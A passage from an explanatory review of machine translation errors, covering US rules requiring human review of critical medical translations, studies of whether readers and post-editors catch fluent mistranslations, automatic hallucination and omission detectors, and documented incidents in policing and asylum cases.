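US law already restricts how hospitals may use such translations. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and discrimination by national origin includes failing to serve people with limited English adequately. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalized the current regulations in April 2024 (National Health Law Program, 2025).

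The paragraph on machine translation, as printed in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires review by a "qualified human translator" in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions would normally meet all three conditions. The rule does not prohibit machine translation, as the legal news site Mondaq points out, but it does not exempt systems that perform well. The Seattle hospital would still need a translator to check its Spanish output, even though the machine made harmful errors no more often than the professionals did.

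HHS sent health organizations a letter about these duties in December 2024. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery summarizes it as requiring review "as soon as practicable" in *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. That wording might let a hospital hand over an urgent translation before checking it. The letter also says an employee does not qualify as a translator merely by claiming to speak the language well.

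According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, HHS justified the requirement by stating that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for use in health care. The later results for Somali and Armenian support that view, but those for Spanish do not. The rule was still in the federal regulations in 2026, and Wu and colleagues cited it as a current requirement that April. It applies to health organizations, not to patients who translate English instructions on their own phones.

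### Potential harm and the alternative to translation

None of these studies tracked what patients did after receiving the translated instructions. A clinician who rates an error as life-threatening assumes that the patient will read the sentence, believe it and act on it. But a patient may have heard the right advice through an interpreter, or may ask a pharmacist or a relative who reads English. The ratings therefore probably overstate how often an error would hurt someone, but nobody has measured by how much. They also don't show whether the doctor who hands over the translation could have caught the error.

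Direct evidence of what patients understand is scarce. Taira's volunteers had to explain the instructions, but they were fluent in English and had lived in the United States for more than 20 years on average. The caregivers in the ChatGPT-4o study had the English text beside the translation. *Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages* describes a more direct approach, a questionnaire on what readers understood from simulated cases that Google translated in late 2024. However, Google also translated the questions, so a wrong answer might come from a badly translated question.

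Many of the samples are very small. The Armenian figure of 55 percent comes from two people reading the same 20 sentences, and its confidence interval runs from 38 to 71 percent. The systems are also old. The newest language model any team used for translation dates from November 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, especially in languages such as Armenian and Somali, where there was most room to improve.

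Professional translation may also be the wrong comparison for many patients. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues note that professional translation commonly takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Elaine Khoong, who led the 2019 study, told Kurtzman that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all".

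The 2019 and 2021 studies found nearly the same accuracy in Spanish and Chinese but gave different advice, largely because they were comparing machine translation with different alternatives. Khoong and colleagues would let doctors hand out a machine translation with the English text and a warning, and have the patient read it while the doctor explains. Taira and colleagues would give the patient the English text, have an interpreter go through it aloud, and then ask the patient to repeat the main points. The second method avoids written translation errors but leaves the patient with nothing readable at home. Still, patients with only English instructions know they can't read them and have a reason to ask for help, which a patient whose mistranslated instructions say to keep taking the kidney medicine does not.

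## Whether readers notice unfaithful translations

Since 2018, researchers have tested whether good style makes translation errors harder to notice. They have studied readers who see only the translation, writers who can read only the original, and post-editors, who correct machine output and can read both.

### Readers who see only the translation

In a pilot study reported in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people in the United States five short passages of machine-translated news. Everyone saw good translations of the first three passages and the last. For the fourth passage, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw a fairly fluent one with the wrong meaning. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then read a human translation and gave new ratings.

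After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, though it recovered with the next good one. After the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to do more damage, because participants would learn that it had misled them. But the average rating of that translation barely changed after participants saw the human version (3.00 before, 3.11 after).

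The participants may never have noticed the contradiction. A comprehension question confirmed that they had taken away the wrong meaning, but no question checked whether they had understood the human translation. The result also depends on a single passage. The clumsy version was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it, so they may have lost trust because it was useless to them rather than because of its style.

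Readers can still doubt a fluent sentence if its content makes no sense. In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) had 63 salaried translators rate neural translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. The translators first saw only the English and scored each segment for fluency and for believability, meaning how likely it seemed to match the original. They then saw the source and scored adequacy. A segment counted as fluent, believable or adequate if its score on that measure was above average.

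The translators believed 93 percent of the fluent segments and 10 percent of those that were not fluent. They believed about 22 percent of the inadequate segments. In one talk, a speaker who had lost film negatives in a fire explained that one film, "Sputnik", was downtown and untouched. The translators found the machine translation "'putnik' was an interactive film" believable. They did not believe another translation, "we need a human body. we should eat it", although they considered it fluent.

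Readers therefore rejected most of the inadequate output, which was fairly easy because these systems produced a lot of nonsense. The Arabic system had the best BLEU score of the three, and readers believed 26 percent of its inadequate segments, the highest share. This fits the warning that better systems make more convincing mistakes. However, the weakest system, Korean, had the second-highest share, 22 percent, so there is no clear trend.

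### The museum experiment

For *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment at a language museum in Washington, D.C. There, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. In each of four rounds, they read a Spanish message with an English translation, judged the translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

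The first and last translations were correct. In the middle two, one group of visitors saw fluency errors, another saw harmless errors of meaning, and a third saw errors of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. The team took some of the translations from language models, including GPT-4, and sometimes altered the Spanish to provoke a mistake. In one case, a message meaning "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct picture showed a floor with characters on it, and the other showed sticky notes on a wall.

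Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. The 353 visitors with some Spanish gave lower ratings to translations with fluency errors, but not to those with errors of meaning. The 63 with no Spanish noticed neither kind, but with only about 21 of them per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Visitors without good Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation pointed to it, and the type of error had no significant effect on their confidence.

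This is the best evidence so far that ordinary readers overlook changes of meaning, including some that language models produce. It shows less about the effect of style, because nobody saw the same error in clumsy English. The error categories also overlap. One of the "fluency errors", "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", mistranslates the Spanish for "string" as "bristle".

The experiment also helps explain the 2018 result. Visitors were slightly less willing to use the translator again after errors that had led them to the wrong picture (2.90 out of 5) than after harmless errors of meaning (3.00), and they were least willing after fluency errors (2.81). Errors of meaning seem to reduce trust once readers discover them. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they could not evaluate them, not because they felt sure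 the translations were right.

### Physicians who could not read the translation

A doctor handing out translated instructions understands the original but not the translation. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) studied 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They read 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions alongside Google Translate's Chinese versions and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. The researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences, and bilingual physicians judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

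The participants first decided without help, then again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality estimate, in which a version of COMET rated how much of the meaning the translation had kept. The other 35 saw a back-translation, for which Google Translate turned its own Chinese translation back into English.

The main score added a physician's confidence for each correct decision and subtracted it for each wrong one. Quality estimation raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation made almost no difference (7.9 and 8.6). But back-translation was the better aid for the more dangerous sentences. The table shows how many physicians made the correct decision on some of the sentences.

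| Content of the sentence | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs, with a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

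Quality estimation mostly helped physicians accept good translations, and back-translation helped them reject bad ones. The quality estimates tended to be too high. The system rated two of nine translations with at least a moderate risk as fully consistent with the English. Yet physicians who used quality estimation had more confidence in their tool (2.6 out of 5) than those who used back-translation (1.6).

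Back-translation should work well for revealing omissions, because the reverse system has little information for restoring a missing word. If *er geht ja nicht nach hause* became "he goes home", the back-translation would probably be *er geht nach hause*, and a German writer could see that *nicht* was missing. But back-translation can hide a word translated in the wrong sense. If a system translates "spring", the season, as the French *ressort*, a metal coil, the back-translation may well be "spring" again. Translating back can also introduce errors that make a good translation look bad. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people booking hotel rooms in a language they didn't know became much more confident after seeing back-translations, although the translations were no better.

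### Generated questions and other aids

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared back-translation with three newer aids. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Researchers had altered human translations to create minor or critical errors. Bilingual annotators considered half of the altered translations safe, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

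| Aid | Correct decisions | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on suspicious Spanish words | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

For the question table, a language model writes questions about the English text and answers them twice, once from the original and once from the Spanish translated back into English. The program marks answers that differ. If the Spanish dropped the "not" from a leaflet's warning, the answer to "Should pregnant women take this medicine?" would change from "no" to "yes". Each passage had fewer than three questions on average, so an error that none of them covered could go unnoticed. The question table's advantage over plain back-translation was not statistically significant.

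Participants rated the language model's explanations and the question table equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, but the explanations more often led them to abandon correct decisions. With every aid except the explanations, participants were better at approving safe translations than at rejecting unsafe ones.

These aids are for someone who can read the original. A patient who knows only Chinese cannot check a back-translation against English instructions. Ki and colleagues suggest generating the questions from the back-translation for such readers, but they did not test this.

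### Errors that post-editors miss

Post-editors can compare a translation with its source, so they should miss fewer errors than people who read only the translation. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this by planting 13 critical errors in translated biomedical abstracts and social media posts. A version of Meta's NLLB-200 had translated the texts from English into Italian and Dutch, and 24 professional translators corrected the translations. The six who worked without highlights fixed only 44 percent of the planted errors. The 18 who saw suspicious words highlighted fixed 60 to 63 percent, depending on how the researchers had chosen the highlights.

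Errors that could pass for correct text were often the hardest to catch. Without highlights, five of the six translators fixed a video game title that the researchers had translated literally, but only one noticed two swapped numbers, and none corrected three wrong acronyms. Three of the six restored a lost negation in "No significant differences were found". Highlights did not help with that error: only seven of the 18 translators who had them fixed it.

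It is also unclear how much of the overall improvement came from the highlights. In one of the groups given highlights, more than half of the translators corrected an acronym that their highlights had not marked. Each group had six people, so some of the difference between groups may reflect who was in them.

The translators in Castilho's study said that errors from neural systems were harder to identify than errors from phrase-based systems. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) gives figures for a similar comparison. In 2014, 43 Japanese students corrected Google's statistical translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs, and in 2017, 28 other students corrected its neural translation of the same passage.

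| | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine output | 31 | 10 |
| Share that students corrected | 78% | 68% |
| Major errors left per student | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students missed a larger share of the neural system's errors, as the critics would expect, but the translations they produced from its output contained fewer than half as many errors. The lower correction rate may not be due to style. If the neural system had eliminated the easy errors, the remaining ten would be harder to spot however they were worded. Yamada also cites a 2017 study in which post-editors of English-to-Italian translations fixed 85 percent of all errors but left a relatively high number of accuracy errors.

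More recent counts confirm that many errors remain after post-editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialised translation, translators left 131 of 358 machine errors (37 percent) untouched, and experts in natural language processing left 68 of 353 (19 percent). These totals combine all kinds of error, so they don't show whether people missed more errors in the more fluent sentences.

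*Beyond Human-Only* (2024) suggests that editors may overlook errors in human translations because the phrasing is familiar, while the unfamiliar phrasing of machine output makes errors stand out. If so, post-editing will become harder as language models write more like people, but this is still a conjecture.

### How to isolate the effect of style

The evidence that people overlook changes of meaning is strong, since it comes from hundreds of museum visitors and from professionals who could see the source text. The evidence that good style makes people overlook these changes is much weaker, and comes mainly from one passage in the 2018 pilot and from two groups of students who were correcting different errors.

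A stronger experiment would put the same error into good and bad English, and include correct translations in both styles. For *er geht ja nicht nach hause*, the four versions could be these.

| | Good English | Clumsy English |
|---|---|---|
| Correct meaning | He does not go home. | He not go to home. |
| Negation lost | He goes home. | He go to home. |

If good style hides errors, readers should reject a wrong translation more often when it reads "He go to home" than when it reads "He goes home". The test also needs correct translations in both styles, because clumsy English might make readers suspicious of everything. Suppose that in good English, readers reject 20 percent of the wrong translations and 10 percent of the correct ones, and that in clumsy English they reject 60 percent of the wrong ones and 50 percent of the correct ones. They catch three times as many errors in the clumsy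 text, but the gap between wrong and correct translations is still 10 points. They have become more suspicious without getting much better at telling the two apart.

Such an experiment would need dozens of passages, errors from current language models, and enough readers who don't know the source language. Martindale and Carpuat also recommended repeating the comprehension question after participants read the human translation, and giving them a personal stake, such as a reward. Visitors in the museum experiment saw more examples and were told when they had chosen wrongly. But neither that experiment nor the other studies here tested the same error in both good and bad English.

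## How well automatic checks find unfaithful translations

Because people miss so many changes of meaning, developers have built detectors that give each translation a suspicion score without needing a human translation to compare it with. The detector flags every translation that scores above a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct translations.

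### Four kinds of detector

The cheapest detector uses the translator's own confidence, the average log probability of the *L* output tokens:

confidence = (1/*L*) Σₜ log P(*e*ₜ | *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ₋₁, *f*)

If a system gives every token in a correct translation of *er geht ja nicht nach hause* a probability of 0.8, the average log-probability per token is −0.22. If it instead writes a seven-word sentence about a committee, giving the first word a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.6, the average is −0.87, and a threshold of −0.5 would catch it. The longer an invented sentence continues, the less its improbable first word lowers the average.

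Another kind of detector uses the network's internal computations to measure the source's share of the influence on each output token, then averages those shares. A low average suggests a hallucination. To look for omissions, the detector instead measures how much each source word contributed to the output. If *nicht* ("not") contributed almost nothing, the translation may have omitted it.

Similarity detectors need only the two texts, not the network's internal values. A separate network, trained on translated text, converts each sentence into a list of numbers called a vector, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors in any language it covers. The detector compares the source vector **u** with the translation vector **v**:

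similarity = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The result is close to 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. LaBSE, a widely used network of this kind, learned to rank the correct translation of a sentence above other sentences. The sentence about the committee should score low, but "he goes home" might score nearly as high as the correct translation because it is about the same thing. Meta's BLASER 2.0-QE is trained further to predict similarity in meaning. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes using BLASER 2.0-QE to collect the bad examples for preference training.

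A related check uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The check multiplies the probability that the source implies the translation by the probability that the translation implies the source. In principle this should catch "he goes home", which contradicts the German source.

Finally, a developer can use a language model as a judge. The prompt contains the source, the translation and a definition of hallucination, and the model outputs yes or no. The judge can check for any error the prompt describes, but it may make the same mistake about the source as the translation model did.

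### Tests on natural hallucinations

Guerreiro and colleagues compared detectors on their 3,415 checked German-to-English translations. Confidence worked best of the methods that need no reference translation, and about as well as the version of COMET that uses one. The version of COMET without a reference found fewer than half as many hallucinations. It could detect bad translations but gave similar scores to moderate errors and complete inventions, possibly because its training data contained few completely wrong translations.

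Simple rules were poor at detecting hallucinations. A search for repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 repetitive hallucinations. A search for identical translations of different sentences flagged 47 outputs, of which 18 were correct and only 10 were hallucinations. Attention concentrated on the marker at the end of the source was also a poor sign of hallucination, since nearly all the translations with that pattern were correct.

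*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) tested newer detectors on the same translations. The table gives two measures as percentages. Ranking is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that isn't one, so guessing would score 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90 percent of all hallucinations.

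| Detector | Ranking, all hallucinations | Precision, all | Ranking, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source contribution | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE similarity | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| Entailment | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |
| COMET without a reference | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |

Three of the detectors were very good at finding output with no connection to the source. They did much worse when they also had to find partly related and repetitive output. Even with LaBSE, about three in four flags were false alarms on this broader task. Source contribution may have lost its advantage because it is an average, and a few invented words barely change the average for a long sentence.

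Both studies probably make detection look easier than it is, because automatic methods selected the translations to be checked. The tests therefore leave out any hallucinations that none of the methods flagged.

### More languages and omissions

These results came from a single language pair. For *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators mark invented and omitted content in the output of a small version of NLLB-200 across 18 translation directions. The languages included Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, which have little training data. The researchers scored each detector on how often it correctly ranked two translations by the severity of their errors.

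On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best score for detecting hallucinations was 0.89 for well-resourced languages and 0.79 for low-resource ones, where systems hallucinate most. The entailment model fell close to chance in low-resource languages, probably because it was trained on too little text in them. Confidence was the most consistent of the older methods across languages, and BLASER matched or beat it.

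*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) proposed flagging translations whose attention patterns differ from those of good ones, and reported success with German, Romanian and Nepali. In the later HalOmi test, this method performed close to chance at detecting hallucinations but had some success with omissions.

Omissions were generally harder to detect than hallucinations. The reversed source calculation worked best, which suggests that the network often makes little use of the words it leaves out. However, HalOmi grades severity by the number of words affected, so a lost "not" counts as less severe than three missing filler words. A good score therefore does not show that a detector finds the dangerous omissions.

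Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, developed a method called contrastive conditioning that points to the missing words. Suppose a system translates *er geht ja nicht nach hause* as "He does not go". The program takes these steps:

1. It parses the source and lists phrases that the translation might have omitted, such as *nach hause*.
2. It deletes one phrase, leaving *er geht ja nicht*.
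3. It uses an ordinary translation model to calculate the average log probability of "He does not go", first given the full source and then given the shortened one.
4. If the translation is more probable given the shortened source, it flags the deleted phrase as an omission.

The program finds additions by swapping the two languages. If the English translation adds "because he is ill" at the end, deleting those words should make the German source sentence more probable under an English-to-German translation model.

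The method works with any translation model, including one unrelated to the system being checked. Vamvas and Sennrich tested it on 2020 WMT competition output in which professional translators had marked the errors. They compared the method with a detector trained on artificial omissions and additions.

| | Precision, contrastive | Share found, contrastive | Precision, trained detector | Share found, trained detector |
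|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions, English to German | 22.3% | 18.8% | 40.3% | 6.1% |
| Omissions, Chinese to English | 25.8% | 62.0% | 49.6% | 9.4% |
| Additions, English to German | 4.0% | 15.0% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Additions, Chinese to English | 1.7% | 40.6% | 4.3% | 4.7% |

Contrastive conditioning found far more omissions than the trained detector but also raised more false alarms. Neither method worked well on additions, which were rare in this output. The trained detector had done well on artificial errors, so its poor results here suggest that real errors differ from artificial ones.

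The precision figures may be somewhat too low, because linguists who checked the flagged phrases found some omissions that all three original annotators had missed. The linguists confirmed 36 percent of the flagged phrases as omissions in English-to-German translations, but only 14 percent in Chinese-to-English translations.

The program also would not normally check whether the English word "not" alone is missing. To limit the number of tests, it deletes only phrases that contain a noun, main verb, adjective, number, adverb or interjection, and its grammar scheme classifies "not" as a particle.

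### Language models as judges

Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on the HalOmi translations (*Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, 2024). They used translations between German and English to choose the prompts, then ran the main test on the other 16 translation directions. The judges only had to say whether a translation contained a hallucination.

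The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. For example, if 100 of 1,000 translations are hallucinations, a detector that finds 65 of them and raises 30 false alarms has an MCC of 0.63. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the best judge on well-resourced languages, averaged the same 0.63. BLASER scored 0.46.

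In low-resource languages, the judges had little advantage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the best average among them, but it was only about level with BLASER. For translation between Spanish and Yoruba, Claude Opus averaged 0.28 and BLASER 0.11, so even Opus was unreliable. Some of the judges may also have been trained on the HalOmi data, which would inflate the results for well-resourced languages.

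Detecting hallucinations does not always require a large language model. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) describes an easier test, in which a model is given two versions of a sentence and picks the one with the hallucination. Entailment models did about as well as the openly available language models. Another option is to combine detectors that catch different errors, as *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) does.

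### Wrong numbers and names

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) examines which errors COMET misses by using it for MBR decoding with 100 samples per sentence. Errors that COMET misses should appear often in the translations selected this way.

In one case, a German sentence gave 1970 as the year a musician called Green left a band, and COMET selected a translation that gave 1980. Across both directions between German and English, 7.2 percent of the numbers were wrong when the 2020 version of COMET selected the translations, and 16.6 percent were wrong with a 2021 version. The figure was 4.4 percent with BLEU, which simply counts matching words, even though COMET agrees better with human ratings overall.

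The researchers then made small changes to good translations and measured how far the 2020 version's score fell when it compared the changed translations with human references.

| Change to the translation | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced in a number | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Whole number replaced | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| One letter replaced in a name | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| One letter replaced in an ordinary noun | 0.41 | 0.30 |
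| Whole translation replaced with an unrelated sentence | 1.91 | 2.06 |

A misspelled noun lowered a translation's COMET score at least ten times as much as a wrong digit did, although readers can usually understand a misspelled word but cannot correct a wrong dose. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples in which numbers and names had been altered and the scores lowered. This made COMET more sensitive to these errors, but the translations selected with it still had more wrong numbers than those selected with BLEU or produced by ordinary beam search. These results come from old versions of one metric, tested on one language pair, so they do not show how well current metrics would perform.

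WMT began a separate competition for finding critical translation errors in 2021. WMT's *Shared Task* lists five kinds of change in meaning: toxic language, health or safety risks, names, negation or sentiment, and numbers, dates or units. Systems had to decide whether each translation contained at least one such error. WMT's *Results of the Quality Estimation Shared Task 2021* (2021) covers translation from English into Czech, German, Japanese and Chinese. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) of Alibaba entered a system that combined a large multilingual language model with measures of how uncertain the translation was.

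The 2022 follow-up shows how much the training data can matter. WMT published results for a baseline that flagged the most suspicious 5.5 percent of a set of English-to-German translations. Removing a restriction on the training data raised the share of correct flags from 16 to 90 percent and the MCC from 0.11 to 0.89. The results for English to Portuguese were almost the same. The large jump suggests that the errors had patterns a network could learn from similar examples. Because the trained detector failed on real omissions, the 0.89 is weak evidence that the baseline would find critical errors in everyday use.

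### False alarms when errors are rare

All these tests contain far more errors than ordinary output does, so the detectors' flags look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose 100,000 translations include 100 hallucinations, and a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 hallucinations and 4,995 other translations.

| | Hallucinations | Other translations | Total |
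|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged translations, or 1.8 percent, are hallucinations. If hallucinations occurred at the 0.02 percent rate that Guerreiro and colleagues confirmed in clean German text, about 0.4 percent of flagged translations would be hallucinations. For half of the flags in the example to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.09 percent of the translations that are not hallucinations.

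The same arithmetic applies to the best language-model judge. The illustrative detector with an MCC of 0.63 wrongly flagged 30 of 900 translations, or 3.3 percent. Among the 100,000 translations, it would find 65 hallucinations and raise 3,330 false alarms, so 1.9 percent of its flags would be right. MCC scores from a set with many hallucinations are therefore a poor guide to how a detector would do on ordinary text.

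Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged translations. If a hospital had people check all 5,085 flagged translations, they would find 90 percent of the hallucinations by reading 5 percent of the text, which may be worth the effort. A warning shown to the public would be wrong 98 times out of 100, and people would probably learn to ignore it. False alarms do the least harm if the program translates the sentence again. When Guerreiro and colleagues did this, nearly all the correct translations that had been flagged stayed correct.

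In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a detector of unfaithful translations on sentences in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, paired with correct English translations and deliberately altered ones. On a test set in which half of the translations were altered, the detector's ranking score was 0.97, and it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the correct translations. It also flagged every correct translation that the researchers paired with the wrong Sinhala sentence, so it does compare the two texts.

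Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran the detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight openly available systems. It flagged 433 from the worst system and 51 from the best, a small version of NLLB-200. But a false alarm rate of 4.5 percent would produce about 67 flags even if all 1,485 translations were correct. The best system's flags could therefore all be false alarms, and nobody checked them by hand. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke note that the strongest systems gave most of their flagged translations a high probability. That might mean these systems' remaining hallucinations are high-probability translations, but false alarms would produce the same pattern.

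### Small additions by language models

Automatic detection does not seem to have kept up as translation errors have become subtler. Current detectors can catch a translation about a committee when the source is about going home, but they have much more trouble catching one plausible extra phrase. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied such additions at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. In one case, the English source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation adds that the programme is North Korea's.

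Vasileva and Sim tried two detectors. One was the company's quality estimation model, trained on about 850,000 translations and then on artificial additions. The other used a word-alignment program to flag two or more consecutive words in the translation that had no counterpart in the source. The main test had 197 English-to-Italian translations that language models produced in 2023. Of these, 22 contained a small addition.

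| | Additions found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation | 4 of 22 | 0 | 100% |
| Word alignment | 17 of 22 | 59 | 22% |

The five additions that the alignment method missed were single words, such as *mozzafiato* ("breathtaking") in a description of a sea view. Lowering the limit to one word would have caught them but produced too many false alarms. LaBSE, which did well on detached hallucinations, was also inadequate for detecting additions this small.

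Both detectors did much better on obvious cases. In a set based on the 2024 WMT competition, the alignment method found all 54 additions with 89 percent precision. Most of the additions were refusals to translate or comments by the model, which a reader would notice anyway. The correct translations in that set also had perfect scores from human raters, so there were few borderline cases to cause false alarms.

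An extra phrase can be legitimate, because human translators often spell out something that foreign readers may not know, a practice called explicitation. For "Al's was around the corner", one language model wrote the Italian for "Al's shop was around the corner". Another expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales". In HalOmi, a Spanish translation adds "of Representatives" to "Speaker of the House". Its annotators marked the addition as a hallucination, though many translators would have made it. The mention of North Korea could also be legitimate if the previous sentence had named the country.

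However, only 3 of the 59 false alarms were clear cases of explicitation, where a translation legitimately adds an explanation. Many of the others came from ordinary differences between languages. For example, "get" became three words in Italian, and the alignment program failed to connect them. Better alignment might therefore remove more false alarms than recognizing helpful explanations would, at least for the 2023 models in this test. Newer models may explain more, and deciding whether an explanation is justified can require the surrounding text, which a detector that checks one sentence at a time does not have.

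## Errors reported from systems in public use

When neither a reader nor an automatic check catches a mistranslation, people may act on it. A few such cases have become public because police, courts, broadcasters or governments were involved. They supplement the clinical studies, in which doctors rated what an error might do to a patient. Few cases come with all five pieces of information needed to judge what they show about neural translation: the source text, the output, the consequence, confirmation from someone in a position to know, and the kind of system used.

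### A greeting and two police searches

In October 2017, a Palestinian builder in the West Bank posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant roughly "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so Israeli police took the post for a threat, arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. An interpreter who blogs as rpstranslations retells the story in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026). According to press reports from the time, no Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest.

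The blog is a secondhand source, and its author earns a living from interpreting, but Facebook acknowledged the error and apologized. The system was probably neural, since Facebook had announced that August that all its translation now used neural systems. The bulldozer made the wrong translation believable, since a two-word phrase is hardly long enough for good style to mislead anyone.

Two American cases are better documented, because courts examined what Google Translate had produced. In September 2017, a Kansas trooper used it on a laptop to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, "Can I search the car?" It produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, but *buscar* usually means to look for something. Google Translate translated the Spanish question back into English as "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora said yes, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A professional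 interpreter testified that the translation did not adequately convey the question. In June 2018, a federal court suppressed the evidence because Cruz-Zamora had not clearly and voluntarily consented. Google's system for English and Spanish had been neural since late 2016.

This translation was fluent but inadequate, and it had a legal consequence. A back-translation would have revealed the error to the trooper. But choosing the wrong sense of a word is an old problem, and SYSTRAN's rule-based system did it far more often than Google's neural one.

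In December 2018 a Pennsylvania state trooper and Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish, passed a phone back and forth and dictated to Google Translate. The app left some of Carmenates' long answers untranslated, and its translation of another answer contained the words "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in the car but did not use them. A court suppressed the evidence, and the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld that decision in December 2021.

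The app first had to turn speech into text, so some of these errors may have arisen before translation began. The trooper could also see that the conversation was going badly. The case shows that people will rely on obviously poor output when it is convenient, a different danger from the one critics of neural translation described.

### Asylum claims

In asylum cases, officials compare an applicant's written statement with what the applicant says in interviews, so a small error can look like a lie. In the best-known Afghan example, from 2020, a US court had rejected the claim of a Pashto-speaking woman whose written statement seemed to contradict her interviews. She had said that she went through a certain event alone, but the statement mentioned other people. A translator working on her case found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we" in a sentence that was good English either way.

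The translator belonged to Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. Its founder, Ariel Koren, described further errors in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2023) and The Japan Times (2023). Translation apps had turned names into months of the year, given the wrong time frames and mixed up pronouns. Koren said the group had "countless examples" and warned that such errors can lead to unfounded denials. Koren also described a case of app failure rather than mistranslation, in which lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their app kept breaking down and they ran out of time.

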